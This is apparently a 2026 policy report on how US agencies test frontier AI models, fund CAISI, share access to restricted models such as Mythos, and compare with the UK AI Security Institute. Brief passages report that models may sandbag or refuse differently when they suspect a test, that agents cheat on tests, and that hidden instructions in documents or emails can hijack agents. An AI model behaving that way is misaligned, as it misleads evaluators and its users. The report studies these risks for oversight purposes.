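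Testers also have to decide how long a model may keep trying, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. If the limit is too low, a model that would have succeeded counts as a failure. Each attempt on the simulated network could use up to 100 million tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek charges $3.48 per million tokens of output from its V4 Pro model. At that price, one attempt would cost at most $348, and ten would cost at most $3,480. Leading American models cost more, and a full evaluation includes many tests, but for a single test like this one, the tester's time probably costs more than the computing.

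Much of that time goes into preparation and checking. A model's score increasingly depends on the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, so testers have to try several setups to find the limit of what it can do. They then have to review what it did. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. CAISI has published research on AI agents that cheat on tests.

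### A worked example: DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in five fields. It chose the sets before it saw any results, so it couldn't pick the ones that made the model look bad. Two sets were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained its model on them. CAISI wrote one of these, PortBench, itself, and the other was a restricted version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2.

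CAISI ran the model on rented Nvidia chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first repeated one of the company's published tests and got a matching result, which made it unlikely that a setup mistake was reducing the model's performance. It also gave every model the same token limits and software for using tools.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
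| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, restricted | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
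| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All fields | Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, and CAISI converts the abilities to a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek V4 multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, and about 61 percent of the time on one that DeepSeek V4 solves one time in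 ten.

DeepSeek V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about that far behind the American frontier. DeepSeek itself reported results level with those of models only about two months old.

Part of the disagreement could come from training on public tests. DeepSeek V4 was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software test but 16 points behind on the private one. However, it was also far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public test that DeepSeek had left out of its report. The company may simply have reported the tests that suited its model.

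The eight-month figure is less reliable than it looks. CAISI weighted the five fields equally but measured hacking with one set of tasks. DeepSeek V4 attempted only some of these tasks, and CAISI estimated the rest of its score from its other results. The mathematics tests barely distinguished the models because every score was above 90 percent. An official who cares mainly about cyberattacks would learn more from the overall figure's hacking component, where GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as DeepSeek V4, than from the overall figure itself.

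CAISI also compared costs and found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. Across the seven, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The comparison counted only tasks that both models solved. It also left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, two of the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 did worst against the leading models.

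A model's score can also change between reports. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 percent on ExploitBench in its report on that model and at 24 percent in its Kimi K3 assessment later in July. The first report gave a margin of error of about one point, so the testers had probably changed something in the setup.

A model may behave differently when it suspects a test. It might refuse a request that it would normally grant, or perform below its ability on a dangerous task, and testers would then think it safer than it is. More realistic tests make this less likely. CAISI built a copy of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of invented files to find out whether hidden instructions in an email or document could take control of an AI agent. Testers can also look for signs of suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but finding none doesn't prove that the model suspected nothing. Testing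 again after release lets officials compare the model's test results with what it does for real users.

### Feedback to the company and reports to officials

CAISI tells a developer privately about weaknesses so that the company can fix them before attackers find them. OpenAI and Anthropic both improved their security after CAISI and UK AISI tested their systems, according to NIST (2025). OpenAI's engineers had known of two flaws affecting its AI agent but thought them useless to an attacker because of other protections. As CyberScoop reported, researchers found they could combine the flaws with a known way of hijacking agents. OpenAI said a skilled attacker could then have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the agent's user on other websites.

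This is good evidence that outside testers can find problems that a developer's own engineers have dismissed. It also shows why testers need to know about ordinary computer security. The attack depended on the system around the model, so a test of the model alone would have missed it.

Officials need a separate report that explains what the test results mean in practice. A cabinet secretary can do little with a score of 32 percent on ExploitBench. She needs to know, for example, that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks without help, and how sure the testers are. CAISI's Frontier Assessment team writes briefings and memos for officials, and the TRAINS Taskforce passes findings to security agencies. Public reports are optional, and in June the White House told CAISI to stop issuing them.

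### Tests that need a classified room

Commercial models normally run on servers operated by the developer or a cloud company. If a question contains secret details of a weapon or of a foreign hacking group, sending it to those servers would be a leak. To ask such questions, specialists need the model to run on a network approved for that material.

Somebody has to build that network first. It needs advanced chips in a secured building, an approved way to bring in the model and each update, and testing tools that work without the internet. It also needs people with clearances to run it, probably including some of the developer's engineers, since few others know how to fix the model when it fails. An agency that builds the network for one model may have to bring in its successor two months later.

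Developers may hesitate to let their model's weights out of their control, because anyone who stole them could use the model without restriction. The Pentagon's contract with OpenAI is one compromise. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the military may use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, with the company's safety systems still in place and OpenAI staff with clearances still involved. Those terms are for using a model, but a tester who wants to measure the most it can do for an attacker would need some of the safety systems switched off.

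CAISI's agreements allow classified testing, but there is no public count of how many of its 40 evaluations included any. The June order gives the NSA the lead role in classified tests of models' hacking skills. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects to this because the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch its mistakes.

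Liu wants federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models and the agencies to keep the final decision. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Adding another assessor would take up some of the 30 days, but using existing facilities would be faster than building new ones.

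Some tests can avoid secrets. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) suggests made-up scenarios that put a model under realistic pressure without revealing classified information. Those scenarios are meant for diplomacy, but a tester could also invent a power company's network and ask a model to attack it. Invented scenarios work less well for weapons, where the secret detail may be what matters. Someone with a security clearance would still have to check that the invented version tests the right thing.

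### CAISI's staff and budget

CAISI does not publish its staff numbers, but Transformer reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times as many people as CAISI. CAISI has six teams, which cover agent security, real-world uses, chemistry and biology, hacking, frontier models and partnerships. On September 30, 2026, NIST listed all six as "not hiring at this time".

CAISI's published work includes an evaluation of DeepSeek's earlier models, summarized in NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, and a test of Kimi K2 Thinking carried out in November 2025. These reports and the three from 2026 are a small part of what it does.

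A third of CAISI's $15 million budget for fiscal year 2026 came from a loan that the government's Technology Modernization Fund provided through September 30. If Congress only repeats its $10 million appropriation, CAISI will have a third less to spend. That appropriation is less than a fifth of the $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI research and measurement, according to a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asking for more funding.

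| Proposal | Yearly amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Current work with modest improvements |
| Institute for Progress, "limited" version | $26 million | Basic evaluations and standards, with little outside contact |
| President's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million | Faster frontier tests and more work on Chinese models |
| Institute for Progress, "equipped" version | $84 million | Every AI readiness task in the 2025 AI Action Plan |
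| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | $100 million | A larger center that also licenses private auditors |

The first bill is limited to $20 million because a House rule barred its supporters from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, according to Transformer.

The Institute for Progress argues that officials had more than a year of warnings that models were becoming capable of large cyberattacks, yet had to improvise when Mythos and GPT-5.5 appeared in the spring of 2026. It cites this episode in support of an $84 million plan. The plan includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and following AI progress, $10.2 million for sharing results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing in leading researchers. The remaining $32 million would cover managers, support staff, overhead,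 outside contracts and computing.

The institute estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. If all the money for the four main items went to staff, it would pay for roughly 150 people. Computing would get only about $5.7 million under the institute's formula. That fits the low cost of a single test, but it may be too little if CAISI has to run large tests on several new models in the same week.

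The institute's plan seems optimistic in assuming that CAISI can build most of its tests early and then use them for many years with few major changes. The mathematics tests in the DeepSeek evaluation had already become so easy that they no longer distinguished leading models. CAISI would probably have to keep writing new tests, so it could not move engineers to other work as the institute hopes.

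More money also wouldn't speed up hiring or lift the ordinary federal pay cap. The institute proposes special pay authorities for senior researchers, and temporary staff from other agencies in the meantime. It also says the administration could increase CAISI's funding without waiting for Congress, because about 70 percent of NIST's $1.1 billion research account is flexible. Moving $17 million, about 2 percent of the flexible money, would raise CAISI's funding from $10 million to the $27 million the president requested, but would leave less for NIST's other laboratories.

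## How can agencies share access to the same models?

In April 2026 the NSA was using Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model and CAISI was reportedly testing it, while CISA couldn't run it. The Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" doesn't explain the difference, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and CISA isn't.

### One agency at a time

The label came out of a contract dispute. According to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but the company insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon called these limits vague and too restrictive.

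Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) explained that the label barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts, but the rest of the government could still do business with it while the two sides fought in court. Most of the dispute had little to do with civilian work. One administration official said the Energy Department wanted Anthropic's tools because it was worried about Chinese attacks on the power grid. The Treasury has a similar responsibility for the financial system. Both departments could use Mythos to find where companies and local governments were vulnerable and help them prepare.

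Several offices were handling requests for access to Anthropic's Mythos model at the same time. Agencies asked the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending and management, whether they could use it, and the office replied by email that it was looking into the matter. National cyber director Sean Cairncross was among those negotiating for civilian agencies generally, and the Treasury was also in talks about access. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles discussed the model with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. People familiar with the meeting expected the next talks to focus on how departments other than the Pentagon would use the model.

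It was hard to find out who had access to Mythos. Anthropic had named only 12 of the roughly 40 organizations that did, and one source told Axios that the NSA was among the others. An official at another agency therefore could not have learned from Anthropic's announcement whom to ask for help.

In early April, an Anthropic official said the company had been briefing both CISA and the Commerce Department on the risks and benefits of its Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Within weeks, Commerce's CAISI was reportedly running the model, but CISA still wasn't. One likely reason is that CAISI had held a testing agreement with Anthropic since 2024, while published accounts mention none with CISA. CISA was also losing staff, though Axios could not establish whether the turmoil slowed it down (*CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*).

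Security teams at banks and power companies look to CISA for threat information and for help deciding what to fix first. Suppose a bank with access to Mythos had found a serious flaw in software that thousands of other companies use. CISA's analysts could have checked the flaw by hand, but without access to Mythos they couldn't have tested how quickly the model would lead another user to the flaw, or whether it could find similar ones in the same product. They also couldn't have used it to scan the government's own software.

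CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around the second week of June, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). That was about nine weeks after Anthropic announced the model and about the same time it released the successor, Mythos 5, on June 9.

Cairncross's office had not yet told CISA how to use Mythos. Technology leaders elsewhere in government had also complained privately that the office had not properly briefed them on using it to scan for flaws. Paubox's *CISA turns to Anthropic's Mythos AI to hunt flaws in federal code*, an email company's blog post, says Mythos finds flaws in federal systems "in hours" rather than weeks. This is weak evidence, but if it is roughly right, CISA went without a very useful scanner for two months.

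### The TRAINS Taskforce

CISA already belonged to the TRAINS Taskforce, a group in which agencies test models together. CAISI chairs the taskforce, which began in November 2024. Its founding members outside the Commerce Department were the Pentagon (including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, it had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST.

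Members lend the group their specialists, equipment and other resources. They develop new tests, and they work together to assess national security risks and red-team models, which means trying to make a model do something dangerous. Their work includes nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. The laboratories named in NIST's announcement of the group's founding include Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which work on nuclear weapons.

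With this arrangement, no agency has to employ every kind of expert. For example, to test whether a model could help someone make a virus more dangerous, a biologist from the National Institutes of Health could write the questions and judge the answers while CAISI's engineers handled the testing software and ran the model.

Membership in the taskforce did not give CISA access to Mythos Preview. The NSA, CISA and CAISI were all members in April 2026, and CAISI, the chair, was reportedly testing the model. Neither NIST's description of the taskforce nor the reporting on Mythos mentions a rule that members get access to a model when the chair does. CAISI's agreements keep its dealings with developers confidential, so it would probably need Anthropic's permission to share access with another agency.

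CAISI could still have run tests on CISA's behalf, and may have done so. That works well for a planned assessment with a fixed list of questions, but less well for CISA's daily work, where an analyst who finds something odd might want to try 50 slightly different requests in an afternoon.

### The order of June 2

President Trump's executive order of June 2 gave several agencies a formal role in judging new models. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". They had to consult the White House and, through the director of NIST, the Commerce Department.

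Before deciding which models pass the threshold, the NSA's director must consult Cairncross, the president's science adviser and CISA's director, among others. The director doesn't have to consult Commerce, so CAISI has no assured say in the designation. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) pointed out that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. CISA gained a much larger role than it had in April, but it still couldn't run Mythos Preview when Trump signed the order.

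The "covered frontier model" designation depends only on hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would not qualify, so the government would have to rely on CAISI's own agreements and the TRAINS Taskforce to examine it.

Developers can take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model they are developing is likely to be covered, give officials early access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, that will use it before everyone else.

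Many summaries get the timing of early access wrong. Under the White House text, developers offer the government access "for a period of up to 30 days before they plan to release" a model "to other trusted partners". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes this as 30 days before release to the public. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, mention trusted partners in their summary but later write that access comes before the developer releases the model "more broadly", which could mean release to trusted partners or to the public.

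The difference can be months. Suppose a company plans to give a model to trusted partners on June 1 and to the public on August 1. Under the order's wording, the government could have it from May 2. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, officials would get it on July 2, a month after the partners. CISA was in a similar position in April, when dozens of outside organizations had a model before it did.

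Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that gave the government two days would still fit the order's wording. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). That would have left time to write a new test for an unexpected skill.

### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days, until July 2, to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with help from the NSA and CISA. The White House announced the launch of the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in mid-July, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Gold Eagle brings together the Treasury, CISA, the Pentagon, AI developers, infrastructure companies and groups that maintain open-source software.

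The Gold Eagle clearinghouse lets agencies share what a model has found without sharing the model. If the Treasury and the Energy Department both scan a program that banks and power companies use, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Gold Eagle can assign the scan to one of them, check the results, and tell the program's maker which flaws to fix first. Cutting duplicate scans is one of its stated purposes. The White House (2026) said in its announcement that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but did not say how many flaws it had received or how many of them companies had fixed.

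A small agency could benefit from this without an account with any developer. It would still depend on others to choose which software to scan, and a program that only water companies use might remain a low priority.

### What the August deadline produced

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. The statement, quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), did not mention the classified tests due on the same day. The NSA may well have finished them too, but no public source confirms it.

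Most of what is known about the framework comes from people briefed on White House meetings with the companies on August 4. They told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several offices would review the models together.

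The framework seems to combine two approaches. Under the order, the NSA's director alone decides which models are covered, but the review is shared. It isn't clear whose opinion would count most in a dispute over whether a model was too dangerous to release to partners.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready to release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this was a change from July, when early versions were also under discussion. Testing a finished model gives more reliable results, because further training won't change how the model behaves. But testing that late also leaves the company less time to fix any problems and gives it more reason to object to a delay.

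Axios's sources also said the framework would limit employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the limit would reduce the risk of a leak and keep a company from using a dangerous model internally before anyone outside had examined it. It would also be a lot to ask of a company, since its engineers may want to use their best model every day.

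The White House let companies comment on a draft of its AI framework, but at the August meeting it did not let anyone scan or photograph the final text, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Companies therefore had to rely on memory for much of it. In September, people involved still didn't know how to engage the government before a release, who would review their models or what made a model "covered". One said the government was in effect assuming companies would know when they were making a frontier model.

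An agency such as CISA that hoped to use the framework also could not look up whether it was entitled to take part in a review. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. Agencies that already had a relationship with a developer may therefore have gained the most from it.

### Clayton's task force

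In October the administration added another coordinating group, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on October 15, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The charter gives it 120 days, until February 12, 2027.

The task force has three committees. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, leads the one on reporting and response. OPM director Scott Kupor leads the one on critical infrastructure, and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson leads the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Cairncross also lead a working group on a voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House shortly before Trump created the task force, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026).

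Michael's committee could help most with sharing information. One of its jobs is to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early about break-ins, hacks and jailbreaks (methods of getting around a model's safeguards). If those warnings went to every affected agency at once, CISA would no longer have to wait for a company to brief it separately. The published account of the meeting doesn't specify which agencies will receive them.

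The task force also commissioned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside advisers, to study AI risks. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, leads the study. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological security and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the control of AI models. Its scope is broader than that of the June order, which concentrated on hacking.

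None of the members named in October came from Commerce, the Treasury or CISA, which hold much of the responsibility for testing models or defending companies. These agencies could still influence the work through staff, and Cairncross deals with all three. But an agency without a member may find it harder to argue that it needs its own account.

Clayton told CNBC in October that recommendations would come soon and in stages, but he could not promise a date, according to 杨's *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布*. The task force has so far focused on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, Gold (2026) wrote in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*. Its first meeting produced no public plan for giving agencies access to models.

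### Four ways to share a model

Agencies could share access in four main ways. One agency could test each model for everyone, a security agency could take the lead, each agency could arrange its own access, or several could use the same model on a shared classified platform. The United States has tried parts of all four. To compare them, suppose a developer offers the government an unreleased model that is very good at attacking the controllers that run water pumps.

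If CAISI were the single testing hub, it could start testing as soon as the developer gave it the model, because it already has agreements with five companies. It would run its usual tests and send the results to CISA, which could warn water companies. But CISA might know of an old controller that hundreds of small towns still use and want to test that too. CISA would have to ask CAISI, whose small staff might be busy with the next model.

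A hub is easy for developers to deal with. If ten agencies each made agreements with five developers, they would have 50 agreements to negotiate and keep up to date. A hub would need five, plus at most ten arrangements inside the government. But everyone would depend on the same few people. When the White House told CAISI to stop publishing in June, there was no second hub to publish in its place.

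OpenAI and others in the industry want the Commerce Department's CAISI to keep a central role, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places specialists in government. Representative Lori Trahan, sponsor of a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, argues that oversight should happen where people can see and question it. Companies may also find Commerce easier to work with than an intelligence agency, so their support doesn't prove that a hub tests models better.

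A lead security agency such as the NSA could assess the danger quickly and accurately. It has many skilled people with security clearances, and it might know whether foreign hackers were already attacking these controllers. Its findings would probably be classified, though, so someone would have to write a version that a water company could read. The NSA is also less suited to judging a model's knowledge of biology.

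Defense One pointed out that intelligence and military hackers can use such models to attack as well as defend. A flaw in a foreign country's water controllers may be useful to them only until someone repairs it. This gives the other agencies a reason to want a way to check the NSA's decisions, though it doesn't mean the NSA would hide flaws from CISA.

Disputes between the government and AI companies can also make sharing access difficult. In April 2026, the NSA's parent department was fighting Anthropic in court and calling the company a national security risk. The NSA still used Anthropic's Mythos model, so the dispute evidently didn't end its access, but a company in that position could reasonably hesitate to give the agency its next model.

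**Separate access.** If CISA had its own account, its analysts could test the old controller themselves that afternoon. This arrangement suits an agency's own work best. But the Energy Department might find the same flaw in a power-plant controller from the same manufacturer, and the manufacturer would then get two reports. Gold Eagle could prevent some of this duplication.

The NSA had Mythos Preview in April 2026, but CISA didn't get it until June. Each agency needs someone to negotiate its access, so the agencies with the fewest staff are likely to wait the longest, even when their need is greatest.

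Agencies could share a model through a classified platform. The model would run on one approved network, and analysts from CISA, the NSA and an Energy Department laboratory could all log in. They could see and build on each other's tests, which could use secret information about foreign hackers.

Parts of such a platform exist. The national laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, according to Horizon. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The June national security memorandum directed the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence director to develop shared exchanges for data and models. It also directed the Energy Department to commission secure computing centers and a range for testing AI. The NSA and the military's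 Cyber Command are separately studying how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems.

Horizon's summary doesn't list Homeland Security or Commerce among the departments developing the exchanges, so CISA and CAISI could have to wait for access again unless the builders include them early. A classified platform would also shut out people without clearances. Neither the roughly 250 recruits waiting to join CISA in September nor anyone at a typical water company could have logged in.

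| | One testing hub | Lead security agency | Separate access | Shared classified platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast for standard tests; slow for follow-up questions | Fast for hacking; slower to tell outsiders | Immediate with an account; weeks or months to get one | Slow to build; fast once a model is installed |
| Duplicated work | Little | Little within hacking | A lot, unless agencies coordinate | Little, if users can see each other's tests |
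| Leak risk | Low | Low | Grows with each agency | Few sites, but a theft could be severe |
| Fit to each agency's mission | Good for general safety tests; weak for daily defense | Good for intelligence; weak for biology and local utilities | Best | Good for cleared staff; poor for everyone else |
| Dependence on a company's goodwill | One agreement per developer | One agreement per developer, in a more sensitive relationship | Every agency needs its own | High at first and again with each update |

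Companies' goodwill matters in every column of the table because the government has no general power to demand an unreleased model. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress" in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. Companies still have reasons to cooperate. Levi and colleagues warn that those that refuse may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or trusted-partner status. The government gave companies another reason to stay on good terms when it imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after the executive order.

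Agencies can run open models without asking the developer, and they can divide up the tests and share the results. Trump's AI framework excludes these models, and a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was never the right tool for Chinese ones such as Kimi K3.

A mix of designs looks better than any single one. CAISI is the obvious choice for the first general assessment because it has the tests and the agreements with developers, and the NSA should handle questions that require secret intelligence. CISA and other agencies that defend particular sectors also need their own accounts. The simplest way to provide them would be for CAISI's agreements to require that named agencies get accounts within a few days of a developer giving CAISI a model with serious hacking capabilities.

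A single government-wide agreement would have spared CISA most of its nine-week wait, but one agency's dispute with a company could then disrupt access for the others. If the Pentagon had been part of such an agreement with Anthropic in February, their quarrel might have cost CAISI its access too. Some duplication is worth paying for, and the agreement should probably allow one department to leave without ending access for the rest.

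### How far should access spread?

Every additional user is another possible source of leaks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (Cal-CSIC, April 2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity center, relayed reports that three people had gained unauthorized access to Mythos, even though Anthropic had restricted it to selected partners.

The risk grows with each agency that gets access. Suppose, for illustration, that each agency has a 2 percent chance per year of letting an outsider use its account. With ten agencies, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent, if the risks are independent. In practice, some agencies are much more careful than others. A stolen account is less serious than stolen weights, because the developer can close the account but can't recall a copy of the model.

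An agency with access to a model may not be able to do much with it. CISA had the model in June without clear instructions for using it. An agency with no one who can check a model's findings might send software makers hundreds of false alarms, which would take engineers' time away from real flaws. Such an agency would be better off receiving checked results from Gold Eagle.

Companies can gain influence by deciding who gets access to a restricted model. One administration official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" and of using Mythos to find "friendly ears in the government". The official clearly disliked the company, but the concern is reasonable. An agency that depends on a developer for a valuable tool may be slower to criticize it, and officials who must each ask for access separately have little bargaining power.

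These arguments were weak in CISA's case. More than 40 organizations already had Mythos Preview, so adding CISA would have increased the number by at most 2.5 percent. CISA was responsible for warning many of the companies that attackers could harm with such a model. Excluding the agency reduced the risk of a leak very little and left it less able to judge what banks and power companies were telling it.

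Wider access also lets agencies correct each other. A second team at CAISI or a national laboratory might get a different result from the NSA's and ask why. This duplicates work, but the extra effort seems well worthwhile for a decision about whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Agencies could have different levels of access to the same model. Most could make do with test results and a list of flaws to repair. Agencies with a specific defensive job and staff who know how to do it could have accounts, with their queries logged. Only a few secure sites would need the model's weights. An agency could move up a level when its work required it, and it would be better to negotiate the terms for that before a crisis.

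The same choice arises outside the federal government. Developers and officials are supposed to select trusted partners together, but in August the White House would not say who the partners would be or whether they could include foreign governments, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). By April, British intelligence officials had access to Mythos Preview through the UK AI Security Institute.

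## How do Britain and other countries organise the same work?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests frontier models. Other parts of government can use models through it. British intelligence officials used Mythos Preview this way, but the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had no equivalent route.

### How Britain set up its institute

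In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He later recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them. That November he announced the institute at a summit at Bletchley Park, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. The institute grew out of the smaller Frontier AI Taskforce. The AI Security Institute's *Third progress report* lists 23 researchers hired in a few months, along with senior recruits from DeepMind and Oxford.

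The institute, like CAISI, originally had "Safety" in its name. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle changed the word to "Security" in February 2025, four months before the Americans dropped "Safety" from theirs. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better fitted the institute's work on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. A Conservative prime minister created the institute, and two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, have kept it.

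### Pay and recruitment

The United States could pay its testers about as much as Britain does. Most technical offers at Britain's AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice. The top of that range is about $195,000, just under the American General Schedule cap of $197,200. Only senior leaders can earn more.

The institute reaches that figure differently, by adding a "technical allowance" to a civil service base salary. A tester at the top level gets a base of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395. Across all levels, the allowance adds between 63 percent and just over 100 percent to the base, while an American agency can normally add a bonus of 25 percent. The British method helps most at the lower levels, where pay of £65,000 is about $87,000. The Pentagon offered the graduate in the earlier example $55,000, although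 the two jobs are not quite alike because the institute wants people with hands-on research experience.

AI companies still pay far more. The Star reported that many of the institute's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, a choice he called "expensive". Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion.

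Britain and the United States differ more in their nationality rules than in pay. The AI Security Institute's careers page says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Every recruit needs a basic background check, but not every role needs security vetting. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, is American. The San Francisco engineer could apply to join his team now. She would take one or two skills tests, perhaps including a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. A British engineer who wanted to join a classified testing team in Washington would first have to become an American citizen.

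Getting cleared for secret work can take longer in Britain than in the United States. SC clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting, the highest level, usually requires ten. A newly arrived American could therefore start testing models quickly but wait years to see intelligence about foreign hackers. The institute employs people from the intelligence agencies who can do the work that requires such intelligence.

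### Checking the budget and staff figures

Official documents partly support Transformer's July 2026 claim that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. DSIT (2025) gives UK AISI's research budget as £66 million for the financial year that ended in March 2026, then £60 million a year until 2030. An earlier DSIT notice gives the same £66 million. The table converts these figures at about $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by The Star's pay figures.

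| UK AISI budget | In dollars | Compared with CAISI's $15 million, including its loan | Compared with its $10 million from Congress alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26: £66 million | $88 million | 5.9 times | 8.8 times |
| 2026/27: £60 million | $80 million | 5.4 times | 8.0 times |

Transformer's figure of "almost six times" is right for the year that had just ended, but slightly too high for the budget in force when it was published. The Star's larger figure of £360 million in government backing cannot be a yearly amount, so it isn't comparable with CAISI's $10 million a year.

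The gap will probably widen. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an extra £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no period, but if the money were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the yearly budget would reach £100 million, about nine times CAISI's $15 million. Not all of the institute's money pays for testing, because some goes to outside researchers, including more than £15 million in grants.

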